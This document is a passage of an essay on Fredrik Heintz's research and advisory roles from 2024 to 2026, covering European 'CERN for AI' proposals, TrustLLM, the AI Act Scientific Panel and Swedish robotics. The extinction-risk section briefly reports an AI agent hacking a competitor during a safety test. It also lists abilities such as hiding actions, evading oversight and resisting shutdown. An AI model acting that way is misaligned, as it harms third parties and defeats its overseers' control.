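The physics laboratory CERN is the standard example of European countries building together what none could afford alone. CLAIRE's *A European Vision for AI* proposed a network of AI centres across Europe with a new central facility of "Google-scale". Scientists from the centres would hold second appointments and spend part of their time at the central facility or at another centre. CLAIRE wanted funding for at least ten years, at about ten times the level of an EU "flagship" research programme. Flagships were planned at about a billion euros each, so this meant roughly 10 billion.

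Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, two of CLAIRE's founders, have made the case most persistently. In late 2023 they argued that the EU's problem was a lack of scale and focus. Networks such as TAILOR could not solve this problem because they spread modest sums over many institutions.

The hardest objection to answer is that 10 billion euros over a decade is no longer "Google-scale". The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend roughly 725 billion dollars on infrastructure in 2026 alone, according to The Good Lobby, a civil society organisation. Much of that spending is for serving customers rather than research, but excluding it would not close the gap.

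The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has a reply that does not depend on matching the spending. It argues that a non-profit laboratory with public and private money could try risky new approaches that companies have less reason to pursue, and would be free of the pressure to "release or perish". This is convincing, but it changes the facility's purpose from catching up with existing AI to looking for a different kind. The central goal of the think tank's plan, *Building CERN for AI*, is to build systems that people can trust, which is close to what Heintz wanted from TAILOR.

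Some supporters thought CLAIRE's kind of proposal was too academic. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki wrote that earlier plans had "focused narrowly on AI usage in science and academia". Others doubt that the comparison with CERN holds, because physicists have to share an accelerator in one place, while AI researchers can use a computer remotely. Hoos and Irgens answered in February 2026 that computing power spread across Europe was not enough, and that talent, infrastructure and long-term public commitment had to come together in a single centre, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026).

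CERN's history also suggests that good arguments from scientists may not be enough. In Seifert's account, physicists campaigned for a shared accelerator without success until France, which wanted to become a nuclear power, took an interest.

### Trustworthy AI as a European speciality

CLAIRE itself supplied a strong objection to making trust Europe's trademark. Its *AI made in Europe* (2023) said that Europe was coming to depend on AI made elsewhere and that "regulation without innovation will fail to solve this problem". If Europe sets the standard for trustworthy systems but buys them from abroad, it has limited influence over how they work.

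The usual reply is that trustworthy AI drives innovation because it needs new solutions, as the Data Innovation Summit argued in its outline for a keynote on TAILOR. The drone monitor is one such solution. But nothing keeps the benefit in Europe. Lean began at Microsoft, and OpenAI could use it as easily as any European university. Trust is a sensible subject for European research, particularly for the hospitals and public authorities that need it most, but it looks much less promising as a way to gain a lasting lead over American companies.

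### Where European policy stood in 2026

The Commission first chose a network, launching a pilot of the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) in November 2025. RAISE was a "virtual institute" to bring together researchers, data and computing power. The pilot had 107 million euros, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission unveils RAISE virtual institute to drive AI breakthroughs in science* (2025). The part of RAISE for research on AI itself was to go to a consortium of leading institutes, under the call described in CORDIS's *Apply AI*. ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026) reports that RAISE was still in its pilot phase at the end of August 2026.

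*The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion article in Science|Business, dismissed the Commission's initiatives as far short of what was needed. It contrasted them with CERN, which twelve countries founded by a binding treaty.

On 30 July 2026 the EU also opened a call for up to seven "gigafactories", large AI computing centres, with up to 10 billion euros of public money and at least 20 billion expected from private investors (ERA Portal Austria, *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, 2026). Stan (2026) noted in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that only about 1 billion euros had been committed at that point and that the chips would still be American. The centres would provide the computing power CLAIRE had demanded, but not the common laboratory.

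Calls for a laboratory continued that autumn. Umbria 24's *Un Cern dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reported in September that the Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi and other researchers had proposed a European AI centre modelled on CERN. In October, 59 European scientists, entrepreneurs and other leaders called for "flagship institutions" in an open letter, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026). They warned that anything left out of the EU's 2028–2034 budget would not exist before 2035.

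On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes it as a planned non-profit research laboratory based on open science, for projects too long-term for private investors and too demanding for universities. It will start with more than 1 billion euros, including 800 million over five years from private partners such as Schwarz Digits and the chip company AMD. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of processor time a year, or about 11,400 AI chips running continuously.

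EFAI is the closest Europe has come to the central facility CLAIRE wanted, though it has about a tenth of the money and half the minimum duration CLAIRE sought. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* reports that early plans for the laboratory gave priority to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), AI agents, robots and other physical AI, and "world models" that predict how an environment will change. It does not list combining learning with explicit reasoning among the priorities. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027. Sweden is not one of the seven founding countries.

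## Roles and statements after TAILOR, 2024 to 2026

When TAILOR ended in August 2024, Heintz had been coordinating a second EU project, TrustLLM, since it began on 1 November 2023. TrustLLM ran until 31 October 2026 and had 7 million euros to build large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, for European languages. Heintz also took on several posts in Sweden and Brussels that gave him more say over how others study and supervise AI.

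### TrustLLM

TrustLLM had eleven partners in six countries, far fewer than TAILOR. They included the University of Iceland, the Icelandic company Miðeind, the Dutch research organisation TNO and Germany's Fraunhofer, according to *TrustLLM*, a page from the Norwegian partner NTNU. The partners started with the Germanic languages, including German, Dutch, Icelandic and Faroese. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on another European model, explains that language models often do badly in smaller European languages because English dominates their training text.

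At the project's launch, Heintz told Linköping University (2023), "We have to lead through innovation, not only through regulation." He wanted Europe to "push our values in the form of new language models". In their project description, *Powering European languages in AI* (CORDIS), the partners promised "the most powerful and trustworthy LLMs in Europe". Heintz gave NTNU a less ambitious goal, saying he would be happy with a reference model that attracted attention around the world.

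The project also aimed to make models more factual. In his April 2024 slides, Heintz distinguished facts that stay the same, such as who invented the Transformer (the design behind most language models), from facts that change, such as which club Ronaldo plays for. A model that learned changing facts from old text will give outdated answers. One remedy is retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and passes the relevant ones to the model, so that it can base its answer on text that people can check and update. The partners released a first version of retrieval software.

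By April 2025, halfway through the project, they had trained a model with 7.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Its training text contained 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 17 Germanic languages and variants. It outperformed models such as Llama-2 7B, according to CORDIS's *Democratize Trustworthy and Efficient Large Language Model Technology for Europe*. This is a weak comparison, because Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, before TrustLLM began. The model was also small for a European flagship. TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages, has 30 billion parameters. These results cover only the first half of the project, but they fall far short of "the most powerful" in Europe.

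TrustLLM did more for the small languages. The partners made adapters for Icelandic and Faroese, which are small sets of extra parameters that improve a model in one language without retraining all of it. They also built EuroEval, a common set of tests covering seven tasks in eight languages. Good tests are scarce in small languages, and machine-translating English ones does not solve the problem. An audit of Icelandic benchmarks found severe flaws in the machine-translated ones. Automatic scoring also has limits, as suggested by the title of a project paper listed by CORDIS, *Prompt Engineering Enhances Faroese MT, but Only Humans Can Tell* (MT is machine translation).

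*Beyond IceBERT* (Einarsson, 2026), a paper from the project's last month, mentions the audit of Icelandic tests. Einarsson used TrustLLM funding to train encoders for Icelandic, which are models that analyse text, for example to find names or grammatical errors, rather than write it. After removing duplicates, he had 9 billion tokens of openly available Icelandic, less than half a percent of the amount used to train the 7.8-billion-parameter model.

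Einarsson tested whether a model trained on English could make up for the shortage of Icelandic text. He replaced its vocabulary with an Icelandic one and continued training it on Icelandic text. For models of about 136 million parameters and up, this worked about as well on four tasks as training from scratch on four times as much Icelandic. His largest model, with a billion parameters, beat IceBERT, the standard Icelandic encoder since 2022, on all eleven tasks, even when trained from scratch. Training it took about eight and a half hours on 16 supercomputer machines with four chips each, so a small country can do this kind of work.

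The models that started from English did very well on a test of common sense, but the English model had trained on 30,000 questions and answers from the original English version of that test. Einarsson thinks this probably accounts for part of the high score, and he left those models out of the ranking for that task.

More text exists in Swedish than in Icelandic, but it is still hard to obtain. TrustLLM and WASP helped fund *Reading the News* (2026), which adapts language models to Swedish journalism through further training. Linköping University reported that about 60 people from companies, public authorities and universities met in Stockholm in September 2026 and concluded that they needed to work together more closely to make good Swedish language data available.

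### Posts in Sweden and at Adra

The Swedish government appointed Heintz to its AI Commission, which published a roadmap for AI in Sweden in 2024. As a member, he could advise the government directly on national policy.

In January 2025 Heintz became co-director of WASP, sharing responsibility for the whole research programme, not just the graduate school, which had grown to more than 450 doctoral students under him. That July he became director of AI4X, Linköping University's centre of excellence in AI.

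Heintz is now vice-president for AI research at Adra, the association that advises the European Commission on research calls. He and Katerina Lindén, a postdoctoral researcher in his group, wrote a chapter on Adra's research agenda for a 2026 book. He is also a lead researcher on two projects that started in 2026 under Horizon Europe, the programme Adra advises on. People who know a field well enough to advise on its funding usually also apply for that funding, which is a standing weakness of this way of setting research priorities. There is no sign that Heintz shaped a call and then won money from it.

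### The AI Act Scientific Panel

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed Heintz to the 60-member AI Act Scientific Panel. The panel advises the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on enforcing the EU's AI law (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). It deals mainly with general-purpose AI models.

Its members' main duties are to alert the AI Office to systemic risks (those large enough to affect the whole EU), advise on how to classify and evaluate general-purpose models, and support market surveillance, in which authorities check products already on sale. Each member serves a 24-month term, which the Commission can renew, and has signed declarations of commitment and confidentiality.

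All members of the panel serve in a personal capacity, and like the 2018 expert group, it has no seats for countries. ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine-learning researchers, described Heintz as "Representing Sweden" when it announced his appointment, but it also described Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto as "Representing China". The European Commission used nationality only to keep a geographic balance, with at most three people from any country. The three from Sweden are Heintz, Markus Anderljung and Hjalmar Wijk.

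The two bodies otherwise have quite different jobs.

| | High-Level Expert Group, 2018 | AI Act Scientific Panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Commission call for applications | Article 68 of the AI Act |
| Members | 52, including companies and interest groups | 60 individual experts |
| Industry and civil society | Inside the group | In a separate Advisory Forum |
| Subject | AI in general | Mainly general-purpose models and their risks |
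| Task | Ethics guidelines and policy recommendations | Warnings; advice on classifying and evaluating models |
| What its work feeds into | Voluntary guidelines | Enforcement of a binding law |

The separate forum partly addresses Thomas Metzinger and Ursula Pachl's complaint that industry had too much weight in the 2018 expert group. Most panel members work at universities, and the others come from public bodies, independent research or civil society. But the panel has less freedom to choose what it debates, because it helps apply rules that legislators have already passed. Members of the expert group could argue over which uses of AI Europe should forbid. Outsiders will probably also hear less about the panel's disagreements because of the confidentiality declarations.

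On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of AI models. It also discussed how far people can monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The Commission's short notice of the meeting does not record what any member said, so it does not show Heintz's views on these topics.

### The risk of human extinction

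Heintz had given an opinion on the most serious of these risks the month before. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, and millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. An AI agent had hacked a competitor during a safety test, and OpenAI and Anthropic had said development needed to slow down.

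Heintz said on *Aktuellt*, a news programme on the Swedish public broadcaster SVT, that he was not afraid AI would wipe out humanity. He judged the risk to be low but said it could not be excluded, according to *Svensk professor om AI-risken* (Söderlund, 2026). He also saw reason to worry about how unpredictable some models are. He thought the big problem was that outsiders have very little insight into the systems and that there are too few independent evaluators. He said more evaluators would improve transparency and understanding.

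Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Over 10% Chance AI Could Wipe Out Humanity, Says Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Briefly's *Shut It Down*, which wrongly calls him a former employee, gives his reason: neither Anthropic nor any other leading company has a credible plan to stop a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, from causing catastrophic harm.

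The two men disagree, but it is hard to say by how much, because Söderlund's article gives no percentage or period for the risk Heintz calls "low". Still, few people would use that word for a one-in-ten chance of extinction within ten years. Heintz's complaint is about existing systems that outsiders cannot examine properly, while Hubinger is concerned about systems that nobody has built yet. Hubinger considers current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's "AISN #81" (September 2026).

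The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks, supports what Heintz said on television about current models. It concluded that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that AI would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. Heintz's university page lists him as a senior adviser to the 2025 and 2026 editions, but an adviser is not an author, so the report's conclusions are not necessarily his.

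The outside evaluators he calls for would help most with this part of the question. They could measure whether a new model is getting better at deceiving its overseers or resisting shutdown, so the public would not have to rely on the company that sells it. His call is also in some tension with his reassurance, because if outsiders can see very little, they have less reason to be confident either that the risk is low or that it is above 10%. Axios quoted a warning that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling".

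Testing cannot answer Hubinger's objection, because a good result for this year's model does not provide a plan for a much more capable one. It could give earlier warning that such a plan is urgently needed. The Scientific Panel advises on how to evaluate models, so Heintz can now press there for the outside scrutiny he asked for.

### RESIST and CHASS

In 2026 Heintz became director of two national research centres, each funded until 2031 with 60 million kronor from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research (SSF). One of them, RESIST, which he has led since May, studies how to make AI systems withstand cyberattacks. It held a launch event in Stockholm on 1 October with people from universities, industry and the public sector.

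CHASS, the Center for Heterogeneous Adaptive Swarm Systems, followed in September. A heterogeneous swarm can include different kinds of drones. Together they could search a large area, watch for wildfires, deliver supplies after a disaster or protect critical facilities, none of which a single drone does well. The centre combines several of Heintz's earlier research topics, including assigning tasks within a team and keeping autonomous aircraft safe.

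### The Robotics Institute of Sweden

Heintz's largest new role came on 2 December 2026, when the Swedish Research Council and the innovation agency Vinnova chose Linköping University to host the Robotics Institute of Sweden, with him as its leader. The institute will receive 425 million kronor over five years and may get another five years, according to Linköping University's *LiU leads cluster of excellence in robotics and AI* (2026). At about 11 kronor to the euro, that is nearly 39 million euros, more than three times what the EU gave TAILOR. The institute brings together researchers from eight Swedish universities, while TAILOR divided its money among 54 partners.

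Heintz expects that robots will soon learn their tasks instead of following a program written for them. He thinks they are not yet reliable "because they don't know when they're wrong". He wants robots that notice when something is about to go wrong and then recover.

This is hard because a learned model can be just as confident in a situation it has never met as in a familiar one. The drone monitor that he and Mattias Tiger developed had the same weakness, since it depended on predictions that could be wrong. Recovery is also difficult, because while a drone that detects a problem can often turn away, a forestry machine halfway through felling a tree cannot simply stop.

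Heintz says the problem is worst where data is scarce, so the institute's choice of test sites makes sense. Its partners will let researchers test robots in underground mines, dense forests, active construction sites and complex factories. Researchers from the humanities and social sciences will study how robots change work, who is responsible when something goes wrong and how to apply the AI Act in practice.

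Heintz also argues that the EU and Sweden must move quickly because AI is developing so fast and the United States and China are investing so much. He believes Sweden needs robots in forestry, mining, factories and healthcare, where employers cannot find enough workers, to maintain its competitiveness and welfare. He wants researchers and companies to work together to "distinguish the real technological shift from the hype".

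Heintz says today's robots are unreliable, so the case for speed is much stronger for research than for deploying them. A hospital short of nurses gains little from a robot that someone has to watch all the time. His argument also doesn't conflict with the calls that September to slow AI development, because those were about the most powerful models and he was talking about robotics in Europe.

The urgency reflects a concern about dependence that goes back at least to TrustLLM, whose partners wanted to secure Europe's "sovereignty with respect to crucial AI technologies". In 2026 Heintz extended this concern to medicine when he co-wrote *A European artificial intelligence sovereignty agenda for healthcare*, a three-page article in the journal *Acta Orthopaedica*. His four co-authors included Amy Loutfi, who succeeded him as president of the Swedish AI Society.
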